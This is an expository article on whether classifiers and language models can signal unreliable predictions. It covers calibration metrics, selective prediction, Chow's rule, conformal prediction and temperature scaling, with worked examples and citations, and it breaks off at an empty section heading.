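# Can a model signal when its predictions are unreliable? Calibrated confidence in classifiers and language models

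## What it means for a model to signal that it may be wrong

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one category from a fixed list. For example, it might assign a medical scan to a diagnosis. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn to do this from labelled examples. A classifier can also output a confidence score, which should be higher when the prediction is more likely to be correct. A user can then accept predictions with high scores and check the rest.

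In *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017) measured a neural network's uncertainty when detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from photographs of the retina. They wanted the network to act like a physician who knows when she is unsure of a case and consults a more experienced colleague. They repeated the prediction for each photograph many times, switching off random parts of the network each time (a technique called dropout), and used the spread of the results as the measure of uncertainty. They found that referring the uncertain photographs to someone else for a decision can improve diagnostic performance.

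Chatbots often give no warning when they are wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports that three popular language models were asked for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and none got the title or the year right. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and gave the year as 2002. Researchers use the term "hallucination" for a plausible falsehood that a model presents as fact. Some hallucinations are easy to catch. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) describes an early conversation in which ChatGPT named the peregrine falcon as the fastest marine mammal. But few readers could spot the invented dissertation title without looking it up, because a true answer would have read the same way.

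Both cases depend on whether a model can signal, for each prediction, how far a user should rely on it. In his lecture slides *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence*, Dietterich writes that "every classifier should also have a model of its own competence." In his scheme, the system computes a competence score for each input, compares it with a threshold, and either outputs the prediction or rejects the input. A model that does this reliably is accountable in a narrow technical sense, which doesn't settle who is legally responsible for a wrong diagnosis.

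The basic definitions come from classifiers, where each answer is one item from a known list and is clearly right or wrong. They are hard to apply to language models, because a language model assigns probabilities to wordings, and the same fact can be worded in many ways.

### From raw scores to a confidence score

The last layer of a neural classifier outputs one raw number per category, the logit, which can take any value. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. It takes the exponential of each logit and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials:

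p(k) = exp(z(k)) / [exp(z(1)) + … + exp(z(K))]

Here z(k) is the logit of category k, and K is the number of categories. Suppose a network that sorts photographs into cats, dogs and foxes outputs the logits 4, 2 and 1. The exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, so the probabilities are about 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The network predicts "cat", and the usual confidence score is the largest probability, 0.844. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023), a comparison of 523 image classifiers, uses this score because almost everyone does and it performs well against the alternatives.

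There is some reason to expect a network's confidence to match its chance of being right. Training lowers a loss that penalises the network for giving little probability to the right category, and *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) cites the standard result that in expectation only the true probabilities minimise this loss. But a real network learns from a finite set of examples, and once it classifies nearly all of them correctly, it can still lower the loss by raising its confidence. The exponential makes this easy. If the cat logit rises from 4 to 6 while the other logits stay the same, the confidence rises from 0.844 to 0.976.

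A confidence score can come from a source other than the softmax, including models separate from the classifier. In *Automated identification of uncertain cases in deep learning-based classification*, Budenkotte, Apostolova and colleagues (2023) combined five networks to classify brain scans as normal or typical of neurodegeneration. They then used additional groups of networks to flag scans the classifier might have got wrong.

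### Noisy data and missing knowledge

A classifier can have good reason to be unsure in two situations. In the first, the data do not determine the answer. If 70% of patients with indistinguishable photographs have the disease, no classifier that sees only the photograph can be right about them more than 70% of the time. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, call this irreducible error Bayes noise. The wider literature calls the uncertainty aleatoric.

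In the other situation, the answer can be found, but the network has not learned it, perhaps because the training set held few similar examples or none. This uncertainty is epistemic, and more training data can reduce it. It grows under distribution shift, when the data a model receives in use differ from the data it was trained and tuned on. Rudner and Toner give the example of a self-driving car trained on San Francisco roads and then used in Boston snow.

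Softmax represents missing knowledge poorly because its probabilities must sum to one over a fixed list of categories. As Rudner and Toner point out, a zip-code reader given an image of a bug splattered across the page has to distribute its probability over the ten digits, with no way to express "none of the above". In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%.

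Whether referring a case to a doctor helps depends on why the network is uncertain. If the photograph is ambiguous, a doctor may do no better than the network, and the patient needs another test. If the network lacked examples of a rare condition, a doctor who has seen it may be able to settle the case. A single confidence score does not separate the two causes, since either could produce a score of 0.5.

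### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and observed frequency. Of the predictions that a calibrated model makes with 80% confidence, 80% are correct. Guo and colleagues write the condition for perfect calibration as

P(prediction is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

The condition applies to groups of predictions with the same score, and any one prediction in a group may be much more or less likely to be correct than its score implies. Dietterich starts from a stricter definition, which requires the probability to be right for each individual input. He notes that nobody can measure this without many examples of the same input, so in practice everyone uses groups.

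To measure calibration, a researcher sorts a labelled test set into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. Plotting one against the other gives a reliability diagram, on which a perfectly calibrated model follows the diagonal. The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into a single number:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of predictions in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

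Zero is perfect. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, and Galil and colleagues followed them.

Discrimination is a separate property that describes how well the score ranks correct predictions above wrong ones, whatever its numerical values. The standard measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Uninformative scores give 50%, and a perfect ranking gives 100%. Psychologists who study how well people judge their own answers have for decades used the closely related gamma correlation, which equals 2 × AUROC − 1 when no scores are tied.

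In Hendrycks and Gimpel's results, a classifier's confidence scores were badly misleading as probabilities but still helped distinguish correct predictions from wrong ones. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten categories, their classifier was wrong about 5% of the time, and its average confidence on those wrong predictions was 80%. But correct predictions usually scored higher still, so the AUROC was 93%. At least on familiar data, then, the order of the scores carries a good deal of information about which predictions are reliable. Rudner and Toner therefore go too far when they write that there is no particular reason to believe that a score of 99.9% marks a more reliable answer than a score of 95%.

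The Brier score combines the two properties. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a correct prediction counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. Dietterich splits it into a calibration term and a refinement term. The calibration term is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy, averaged over the bins. The refinement term is the average of accuracy × (1 − accuracy), which is small when the predictions in each bin are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. He gives the example of a useless classifier that always predicts the same category with confidence 0.7, on data of which 70% belong to that category. Its calibration term is zero, and its refinement term is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

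### Declining to predict

In selective prediction, a model predicts only when its confidence score passes a threshold. Otherwise it abstains, for example by referring the case to a person. Coverage is the share of inputs on which the model predicts, and selective risk is the error rate among those predictions. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, and also lowers selective risk if the score discriminates well between correct and incorrect predictions.

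A risk-coverage curve plots the selective risk at every level of coverage. Galil and colleagues show the curve for a small network on CIFAR-10 with an error rate of about 5% when it classifies every image. When it rejects the 20% of images with the lowest scores, the error rate on the rest falls to about 0.5%.

Rabanser and Papernot compare such a curve with the best possible one, which comes from accepting every correct prediction before any wrong one. With this perfect ordering, a model with 80% accuracy would make no errors up to 80% coverage, and its error rate would then rise to 20% at full coverage. Real models fall short of this, partly because of Bayes noise, which no score can remove.

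### Three models with the same accuracy

Take 1,000 images and three models, each of which classifies 800 of them correctly.

Model A gives every image a confidence of 0.80. Model B gives 0.95 to 600 images and 0.575 to the other 400, and it is calibrated in both groups because it classifies 570 of the 600 and 230 of the 400 correctly. Model C makes the same predictions and sorts the images into the same two groups, but gives the first group 0.99 and the second 0.90.

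A and B have an ECE of zero. For C the gap is 0.04 in the larger group and 0.325 in the smaller one, so its ECE is 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.325 = 0.154. If B and C keep only the 600 images they score highest, they keep the same 600 and each makes 30 errors, a selective risk of 5%. A gives every image the same score, so it could only choose 600 at random, which would leave the error rate at 20%.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
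|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0 | 0.154 |
| Brier score | 0.160 | 0.126 | 0.169 |
| AUROC | 50% | 78% | 78% |
| Errors that the scores imply, out of 1,000 | 200 | 200 | 46 |
| Actual errors | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Error rate on the best 600 | cannot choose | 5% | 5% |

Averaging the scores from A or B gives the correct number of mistakes to expect in a batch of new, unlabeled images, 200, while C's scores suggest 46. B and C can help decide which images to send to a doctor, but A can't, because its scores don't separate doubtful images from the rest. Calibration supports estimates of average error, while abstention needs discrimination. The Brier score combines the two and ranks C last, below even A.

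Even model B's confidence doesn't flag every error. If a doctor reviews B's 400 doubtful images, they will catch 170 of its 200 errors, but they will also review 230 images that B classified correctly. The other 30 errors go unreviewed because B gave them a confidence of 0.95.

Calibration's role in abstention is to set the threshold. Suppose an undetected error costs eight times as much as a doctor's review, and the doctor is always right. Accepting a prediction with confidence p then costs 8 × (1 − p) on average, against 1 for a review, so the sensible rule is to refer every image with confidence below 0.875. Under this rule, B refers 400 images and lets 30 errors through, for a total cost of 640. A refers everything and costs 1,000. C refers nothing, since even its doubtful images score 0.90, and its 200 errors cost 1,600. An engineer with a few hundred labelled test images would find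 that C's threshold should be between 0.90 and 0.99, and C would then do exactly as well as B. Recalibration methods such as temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one fitted constant, are meant to make a model like C behave like B. No function of A's score alone could do the same for A, because A gives every image the same score.

*What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?*, an essay on the ICLR Blogposts site, makes this argument and says that the research literature confuses the two properties. Its main example is the introduction to the paper by Guo and colleagues, which became the standard reference on calibration in deep learning. They write that in automated health care "control should be passed on to human doctors" when a network's confidence is low, and conclude that the network should provide calibrated confidence. But passing on the doubtful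 cases is selective prediction, and a network could be perfectly calibrated by their definition, as Model A is, without giving any reason to refer one patient rather than another. The essay finds the same confusion in several later papers and blames part of it on the word "overconfident", which ordinarily describes a person's attitude in a particular situation but in this literature means that average confidence exceeds average accuracy.

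The essay is right about the logic. The choice of metric can also hide the difference completely, as an example from Galil and colleagues shows. One stock-market model is right 95% of the time and always reports 0.95. Another is right only 40% of the time, but reports 0.6 whenever it is right and 0.4 whenever it is wrong. An investor who ignores every prediction scored 0.4 never loses money with the second model, but the first has the better ECE and Brier score. AUROC does show the second model's advantage. Galil and colleagues add that it is just as easy to construct cases in which AUROC misleads and ECE does not, and that the choice of metric should depend on the application.

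The two properties are logically independent, but they may be less so in real systems. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) examined the effect of rejecting, step by step, the low-confidence predictions of a model that predicts 25 clinical conditions. The worse the calibration on patients who had a condition, the less the rejections helped, and for some conditions they made the results worse. A common cause could explain this correlation, since a model that has seen few patients with a condition may well get both the values and the order of its scores wrong. Even so, poor calibration on a rare category can be a useful warning sign.

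Rejecting some inputs can improve calibration on the rest while lowering accuracy. *Improving Predictor Reliability with Selective Recalibration* (2024) tested a method that rejects inputs to calibrate the remaining ones better. On distorted versions of everyday photographs, it tended to reject low-confidence images, and both the expected calibration error (ECE) and the accuracy of the accepted predictions improved. On RxRx1, a collection of microscope images of cells, it tended to reject high-confidence images, which the model more often classified correctly. The ECE of the accepted predictions could still improve, but their accuracy fell below that of the full set, a drop that ECE alone would not reveal.

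## What can be proved about classifiers that decline to predict

In the example of the three models, an undetected error cost eight times as much as a doctor's review, and the policy with the lowest average cost was to refer every image with a confidence below 0.875. This is a case of Chow's rule, the oldest result on abstention. Chow (1957), who was designing machines to read printed characters, assigned a cost to each kind of error, to rejections and to correct readings, and looked for the system with the lowest average cost.

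### Chow's rule

Suppose that an error costs 1, abstaining costs c, and a correct prediction costs nothing. Write P(k | x) for the probability that input x belongs to category k. Predicting k then has an expected cost of 1 − P(k | x), which is lowest for the most probable category. Abstaining is cheaper than even this best prediction when 1 − max P(k | x) > c, so the rule is

abstain if max P(k | x) < 1 − c.

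If the two sides are equal, both choices have the same expected loss. The rule picks an option with the lowest expected loss for every input, so no other rule can have a lower average loss. In the earlier example, c was 1/8, which gives the threshold of 0.875.

With two categories, the more probable one always has a probability of at least 0.5, so the rule can lead to abstention only if c is below 0.5. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, keep c below 0.5 for any number of categories. Under that restriction, a classifier should abstain whenever it is more likely to be wrong than right.

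The derivation requires the true probabilities. Chow assumed the statistics of the characters and the noise were known, but a neural network only estimates the probabilities, and the rule can fail badly when those estimates are wrong, as it did for Model C.

Raising the threshold fixed Model C because its scores, though inaccurate, still ranked its predictions correctly. Other errors need more than a higher threshold. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's single threshold no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different categories. If a network exaggerates its confidence in "healthy" but not in "diseased", a score of 0.9 is weaker evidence for "healthy" than for "diseased", so "healthy" should have to pass a higher threshold.

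Charoenphakdee and colleagues avoid estimating the probabilities. If c is 0.2, a user needs to know only whether the top probability exceeds 0.8, not whether it is 0.88 or 0.96. So they train one yes-or-no classifier per category and penalise its two kinds of mistake unequally. If a false "yes" carries four times the penalty of a false "no", a classifier minimises its expected penalty by answering "yes" only when the probability of its category exceeds 0.8. If every classifier answers "no", the system abstains. This matches Chow's rule exactly if the classifiers are ideal, but classifiers trained on finite data are not.

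### Coverage and risk without costs

It is often hard to assign a numerical penalty to abstention, for example when an autopilot hands control back to the driver (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017, *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*). *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) had already set out a framework that needs no such penalty. In this framework, a selective classifier consists of a classifier f, which assigns a category, and a selection function g, which equals 1 if the system accepts the prediction and 0 if it answers "don't know". Coverage is P(g(x) = 1), and selective risk is P(f(x) is wrong | g(x) = 1).

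El-Yaniv and Wiener used the term "risk-coverage trade-off" for the relation between a classifier's error rate on the inputs where it makes a prediction and the share of inputs where it makes one. They analysed it for noise-free data, in which the input fully determines the category. With such data, a learner can sometimes avoid errors altogether if one of the candidate classifiers is perfect, even if the learner does not know which. When all the candidates that fit the training examples agree on a new input, their answer must be right, because the perfect candidate is among them. The learner can predict on those inputs and abstain on the rest. This guarantee does not apply to most medical images, because the image does not fully determine the category.

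With noisy data, a user can fix a cost for abstention, a maximum selective risk or a minimum coverage. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, prove that all three lead to the same kind of rule: rank inputs by their true probability of error, accept those below some cut-off and reject those above it. An exchange argument shows why. Suppose a rule accepts an input with a 30% chance of error and rejects an equally common one with a 10% chance. Swapping the two lowers the selective risk and leaves coverage unchanged, so the first rule was not the best. The choice between cost, risk and coverage only determines where to put the cut-off. (Franc and colleagues knew of no earlier formal definition of the version with a minimum coverage, but *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) credits Chow with the optimal rule for it in 1957.)

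If many inputs have scores exactly at the cut-off, the best rule may have to accept some of them at random. Model B was right on 95% of its 600 high-scoring images and on 57.5% of the other 400. To get the most coverage with a selective risk of 10%, a user would accept all 600 and a random 23% of the 400. That gives about 69 errors in 692 accepted images.

This result formally supports the earlier point that abstention depends on discrimination, since any score that ranks inputs by their true error probabilities is enough to build the best rule. Nobody can observe those probabilities, but a user can take whatever score the network provides, measure how often accepted predictions are wrong, and put a limit on the error rate.

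### Choosing a threshold on held-out data

Geifman and El-Yaniv start from a trained classifier, a confidence score and a set of labelled cases that the classifier did not see in training. The user chooses a target error rate r and a small probability δ of missing it. The aim is a threshold for which

P(selective risk > r) < δ,

where the probability refers to the random draw of the held-out cases.

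For a single threshold fixed in advance, the calculation is a standard one for binomial data. Suppose that the threshold accepts 1,000 held-out cases and the classifier gets 10 of them wrong. The observed error rate is 1%, but the true rate could be higher and the sample lucky. The upper limit is the rate b at which a sample with 10 errors or fewer would have a probability of only δ. In general, for e errors in m accepted cases, b solves

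sum over j from 0 to e of C(m, j) × b^j × (1 − b)^(m − j) = δ,

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of m. With δ = 0.05, 10 errors in 1,000 give an upper limit of about 1.7%. Geifman and El-Yaniv note that no tighter limit is possible in this setting. Hoeffding's inequality, a common shortcut that avoids solving the equation, would give about 4.9%.

A user who tries several thresholds and keeps the best needs a correction, because the best one may have had a lucky sample. Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure limits the number of attempts:

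1. Sort the held-out cases by confidence.
2. Set the threshold at the score of the middle case and compute the upper limit on the error rate.
3. If the limit is below the target, lower the threshold to accept more cases. Otherwise, raise it.
4. Repeat, halving the range of possible thresholds each time.

With 2,000 held-out cases, this takes 11 steps. Each step uses δ/11 instead of δ, so that the probabilities of failure add up to at most δ. This raises the upper limit for 10 errors in 1,000 accepted cases from 1.7% to about 2.1%.

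The published proof is only a sketch, and it treats each threshold as fixed in advance, although every threshold after the first depends on errors counted at earlier steps. A user can avoid this problem by choosing the threshold on one set of cases and computing the limit on another.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the procedure on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They used about 25,000 images to choose the threshold and about 25,000 others to check the result. With δ set at 0.001, they could guarantee with 99.9% probability that ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, would have an error rate of at most 2% while accepting 59% of the images. The error rate on the images reserved for checking was 1.9%. Across all their experiments, on ImageNet and two smaller collections, the error rate on the reserved images never exceeded the guaranteed limit.

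The 59% figure is for top-5 classification, in which the network names five categories and counts as right if the true one is among them. When the same network had to name a single category, its coverage under the 2% guarantee was only 26%, so a person would have had to label about three quarters of the images. Coverage rose to 49% for an error target of 5% and to 65% for a target of 10%.

The guarantee holds even if the scores are uncalibrated or poor. A poor score reduces coverage, and if it is bad enough, the search may end without reaching the target, so the user must check the limit the procedure returns. On ImageNet, Geifman and El-Yaniv compared the softmax score with the spread of repeated predictions under dropout. At 60% coverage, single-category predictions had an error rate of 10% with the softmax score and more than 20% with dropout.

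### Prediction sets from 99 examples

Conformal prediction produces sets of categories that contain the true category at a rate chosen in advance. The size of each set depends on the input, whereas a top-5 prediction always contains five categories, however easy the photograph. Vovk and others developed the method from 1999 onwards, and researchers have since adapted it to text. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) explains the most widely used version, split conformal prediction, for a trained image classifier. Split conformal prediction needs a calibration set, which consists of labelled examples that were not used in training.

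Suppose that there are 99 calibration examples and that the user will tolerate sets that miss the true category 10% of the time.

1. For each calibration example, compute a score equal to 1 minus the softmax probability of the true category. A high score means that the network gave the truth little probability.
2. Sort the 99 scores from lowest to highest.
3. Take the 90th smallest as the cut-off. The position is (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90, rounded up when it is not a whole number.
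4. For a new image, compute the same score for every possible category and put in the set each category whose score does not exceed the cut-off.

If the cut-off, the 90th smallest score, is 0.85, the set contains every category with a softmax probability of at least 0.15. The photograph with probabilities of 0.844 for cat, 0.114 for dog and 0.042 for fox gets the set {cat}. A photograph with 0.50, 0.42 and 0.08 gets {cat, dog}. A more accurate network might have a cut-off of 0.40. A category would then need a probability of at least 0.60, so the second photograph would get an empty set. Some versions of the method include an adjustment to prevent this.

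The proof considers the score that the new image would get for its true category, together with the 99 calibration scores. If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration examples, nothing distinguishes its score from the rest, so, assuming no ties, it is equally likely to hold any of the 100 ranks. The set contains the true category exactly when the new score is no higher than the 90th smallest calibration score. This means the new score must be among the 90 smallest of all 100, which has probability 90/100.

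For n calibration examples and a tolerated miss rate α, the same argument shows that the prediction set contains the true category with a probability between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). In conformal prediction, this probability is called coverage, a term that in selective prediction means the share of accepted inputs. The calibration set can be very small, but if it is too small, the prediction set has to include every category. With eight examples and α = 0.1, for instance, step 3 requires the ninth smallest of eight scores, which does not exist.

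The proof holds regardless of the quality of the network or the choice of score. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that even random scores would give valid sets, but the sets would be random collections of categories, large enough to contain the true category 90% of the time. As with the selective guarantee, a better score makes the output more useful but doesn't affect whether the guarantee holds.

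The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. A user has only one, and its cut-off may be too low or too high. With 99 examples, the long-run coverage from one calibration set varies around 90% with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. With 1,000 examples, roughly the number Angelopoulos and Bates recommend, it typically lies between 88% and 92%. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, derives a binomial limit much like the one for selective risk. By his formula, a user with 1,000 examples and a 10% target can be 95% sure of drawing a calibration set that gives a long-run miss rate below about 11.6%.

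### New cases must resemble the old ones

The proof relies on the new score being equally likely to hold any rank. The formal condition is exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the calibration examples and the new case would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one fixed population satisfy this condition, and Geifman and El-Yaniv assume such draws for their selective guarantee.

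A hospital can violate this condition by buying a new camera or treating a different population. Even if the camera and population stay the same, the condition can fail if doctors start sending only their difficult cases to the software. Scores for the true category would then tend to be higher than those in the calibration set, and more of them would exceed the cut-off. The theorem puts no limit on how many. A later section reports how often classifiers fail in tests on unfamiliar data.

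A user who suspects such a change can collect new labelled cases and repeat the calibration. Without new labels, the user gets no warning that the original guarantee no longer holds, because the software keeps producing prediction sets that look normal.

### What one patient can conclude

Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee is an average over patients. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) imagine a doctor who gives each patient a range for how much a drug will lower their blood pressure. Ranges with 95% coverage could still be wrong for every patient under 25 if they are right often enough for older patients. Vovk makes the same point with a procedure that errs for 10% of men and no women, which gives an average error rate of 5% in a population that is half men.

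A patient can conclude that the procedure gives a set containing the right diagnosis for 90% of people drawn from the population that supplied the calibration data. If she knows nothing that distinguishes her from others in that population, 90% is a reasonable probability for her own case. But she and her doctor usually know more, such as her age, her symptoms and the set itself. A set that lists every possible diagnosis is certain to contain the right one, and an empty set can't contain it. So 90% can't be the probability for every patient once the doctor has seen the set.

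Prediction sets that meet a coverage guarantee overall can still miss the true diagnosis more often when they contain only one diagnosis. This matters when a clinic uses set size to decide which cases to refer. Suppose 500 of 1,000 patients get a set with a single diagnosis, and the clinic accepts those diagnoses and refers the other 500 patients to a doctor. The sets miss the true diagnosis for 100 patients overall, as the guarantee allows. If all 100 are among the patients with a single diagnosis, 20% of the accepted diagnoses are wrong. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend measuring coverage separately for sets of different sizes, which would reveal the problem. To control the error rate among accepted diagnoses, known as selective risk, a clinic should set a limit on it directly.

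That limit is also an average over all accepted images. If 1% of them show a rare disease and the classifier misses it every time, the error rate can still be below 2%, even though every accepted prediction for a patient with that disease is wrong.

### Why no method can guarantee each input

A patient would prefer a guarantee that held for people exactly like her. The prediction set would then have to contain the true label with probability at least 1 − α given her input x, for almost every x and under any data distribution. Vovk, and Lei and Wasserman (2012) in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, prove that no useful method can achieve this when inputs do not repeat.

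For classification, suppose that a method usually leaves diagnosis y out of the set for a particular scan x. Now imagine a second world, identical except that every patient in a tiny region around x has diagnosis y. If the region is small enough, the data will almost certainly contain no patient from it. The method would then receive the same data in both worlds and usually leave out y in both, even though y is the correct diagnosis for x in the second. A guarantee that covers every possible distribution must also hold in the second world, so the method must include y with probability at least 1 − α. The same applies to every other diagnosis.

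With ten possible diagnoses and a 90% guarantee, the set must therefore contain at least nine diagnoses on average. A method could do as well without looking at the scan by listing all ten diagnoses 90% of the time and none the other 10%. Lei and Wasserman show that when the method predicts a number instead of a category, as in the blood pressure example, the ranges must be infinitely long.

The same difficulty affects the probabilities that Chow's rule takes as known. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) cites similar impossibility results for estimating the average outcome at each input. If disease is coded as 1 and health as 0, the average outcome among patients with a given scan is the true probability of disease.

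These results apply to methods that make no assumptions about the distribution. If inputs repeat, as they might on a form with three yes-or-no questions, a method can calibrate on earlier cases with the same answers. Otherwise it needs an assumption about how outcomes are related between patients with different inputs. Lei and Wasserman assume, roughly, that the distribution of outcomes changes smoothly with the input. Their method then approaches the correct coverage at each input as the data grows, and its guarantee of average coverage holds even if the assumption is false. The assumption is plausible for many medical measurements, but a finite sample cannot rule out exceptions in regions where it has no cases.

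### Guarantees for groups

A weaker aim is to protect groups of patients. Barber and colleagues consider a guarantee of 95% coverage for every group that makes up at least 10% of the population, including groups that nobody has named. One crude way to get it is to raise the average coverage to 99.5%. The sets then miss the truth for 0.5% of the population, so even if every miss falls in one group of 10%, that group's miss rate is 5%. But sets with 99.5% coverage can be very large, and Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better. The guarantee is so demanding because it applies to any collection of patients, however little they have in common.

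Coverage can be guaranteed for groups chosen in advance. If a hospital wants 90% coverage for men and for women, it can run the calibration separately for each. Vovk proves that this works, and that calibrating separately for each true category controls how often the sets miss a particular disease. Lei and Wasserman divide the range of inputs into cells and obtain a guarantee for each cell. Barber and colleagues construct a method for groups of patients who are similar by some measure of distance. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) gives guarantees for weighted averages of cases, which is another partial way around the impossibility result.

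Separate calibration requires enough labelled cases in every group. If a disease affects 1% of patients, a calibration set of 1,000 contains about ten people who have it. For a 10% miss rate, the cut-off for that disease is the highest of the ten scores, because (10 + 1) × 0.9 rounds up to 10. If the network gave the disease almost no probability for even one of those ten patients, that patient's score sets the cut-off, and the disease will appear in nearly every patient's set. With only eight people who had the disease, the method would have to include it in every set. Dividing patients further, by age or by hospital, would leave even fewer cases in each group.

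## Classifiers tested on data like their training data

The guarantees for selective and conformal prediction are only as useful as the confidence scores they rely on, and only experiments can show how good a real network's scores are. Most researchers run these experiments in the easiest setting, training a network on part of a collection of labelled images and testing it on the rest, so that the test images resemble the training images.

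### Overconfidence in deep networks

In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks, which were small by later standards, typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on tasks with two categories. In 2017, Guo and colleagues measured calibration in much deeper networks. On CIFAR-100, which contains small photographs in 100 categories, they compared LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s, with ResNet-110, which has 110 layers. LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy. ResNet-110 classified more images correctly, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, and its ECE was 16.53%, compared with 4.85% for LeNet. Most of the networks Guo and colleagues tested had an ECE between 4% and 10%.

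Guo and colleagues then varied the design of their networks. The ECE grew as they added layers or widened them, and it was higher with batch normalisation, a technique that rescales the signals inside a network to make training easier. It fell when they increased weight decay, a penalty on large weights. They do not claim to have found the cause, but the training record of one ResNet suggests a mechanism. Late in training, its error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while its loss on the same images rose. The loss is largest for confident mistakes, so the network was getting more labels right while giving worse probabilities.

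### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues found that one extra number, fitted after training, removed most of the miscalibration. Temperature scaling divides every logit by a constant T, the temperature, before the softmax:

p(k) = exp(z(k)/T) / [exp(z(1)/T) + … + exp(z(K)/T)]

A temperature above 1 pulls the probabilities together, and a temperature below 1 pushes them apart. For the photograph with logits 4, 2 and 1 for cat, dog and fox, a temperature of 2 gives 2, 1 and 0.5. The probability of "cat" falls from 0.844 to 0.629, while "dog" rises to 0.231 and "fox" to 0.140. An engineer chooses T by running the trained network on held-out labelled examples and picking the value that gives the lowest average loss, without changing the network's weights.

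Temperature scaling cut the ECE from 16.53% to 1.26% for ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100, and from 5.48% to 1.86% for a 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet.

Temperature scaling divides all the logits by the same positive number, so the largest logit stays largest and neither the predicted label nor the accuracy changes. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that no other linear adjustment of the logits has this property. Matrix scaling, for example, replaces each logit with a weighted sum of all the logits plus a constant, so it can change a predicted label from "cat" to "dog". With 100 categories, it also has 10,100 parameters to fit, while temperature scaling has one. When Guo and colleagues fitted them on 5,000 images, the ECE of ResNet-110 rose to 25.49%. Mattei and Loureiro report that later researchers made matrix scaling competitive by restricting its parameters.

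Fitting the temperature is usually easy, since the loss has a single lowest point as long as the classifier gets at least one held-out example wrong. If it gets them all right, lowering the temperature always improves the loss, and the procedure pushes every confidence towards 100%. A classifier that is right 98% of the time has about a 36% chance of making no mistakes on 50 labelled scans. As a safeguard, Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding temperatures below 1.

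Temperature scaling preserves the order of the categories within each image but can change the order of images ranked by confidence. Suppose one photograph has probabilities of 0.62, 0.19 and 0.19, and another has 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01. The first starts with the higher confidence, but at a temperature of 2 its confidence falls to 0.47, while the second's falls only to 0.52. This cannot happen with two categories. In *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, a doctoral thesis on selective prediction, Rabanser (2025) concludes that simple recalibration after training cannot repair a poor ranking.

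### Newer architectures

Results from 2017 suggested that networks would become less well calibrated as they became more accurate. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) tested this on 180 image classifiers from 16 families. On ImageNet, several recent families were both more accurate and better calibrated than the 2017 networks. The best were Vision Transformers, which process images with the architecture behind language models, and MLP-Mixers. Neither uses convolution, the sliding filters that ResNets use. Both kept their calibration advantage after Minderer and colleagues applied temperature scaling to every model.

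The two studies conflict less than the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) suggests when it treats them as a sign that researchers disagree about calibration. Minderer and colleagues also found that, within most families, larger models had a higher ECE and longer training made a model more accurate but less calibrated. One of their families, BiT, consists of ResNets, and its results after temperature scaling agreed with those of Guo and colleagues. The 2017 trend therefore holds within most families, but it did not predict the calibration of later designs, because they were better calibrated to begin with.

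It is less clear why the newer designs are better. Minderer and colleagues suspect the architecture itself. They ruled out the amount of pretraining data, because versions of a BiT model pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images had ECEs of 1.85%, 1.82% and 1.85% after temperature scaling. Mattei and Loureiro add that theoretical work on simpler models has found calibration getting better and then worse, or the reverse, as models grow, so overfitting in large networks probably doesn't fully explain overconfidence.

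### Training on random noise first

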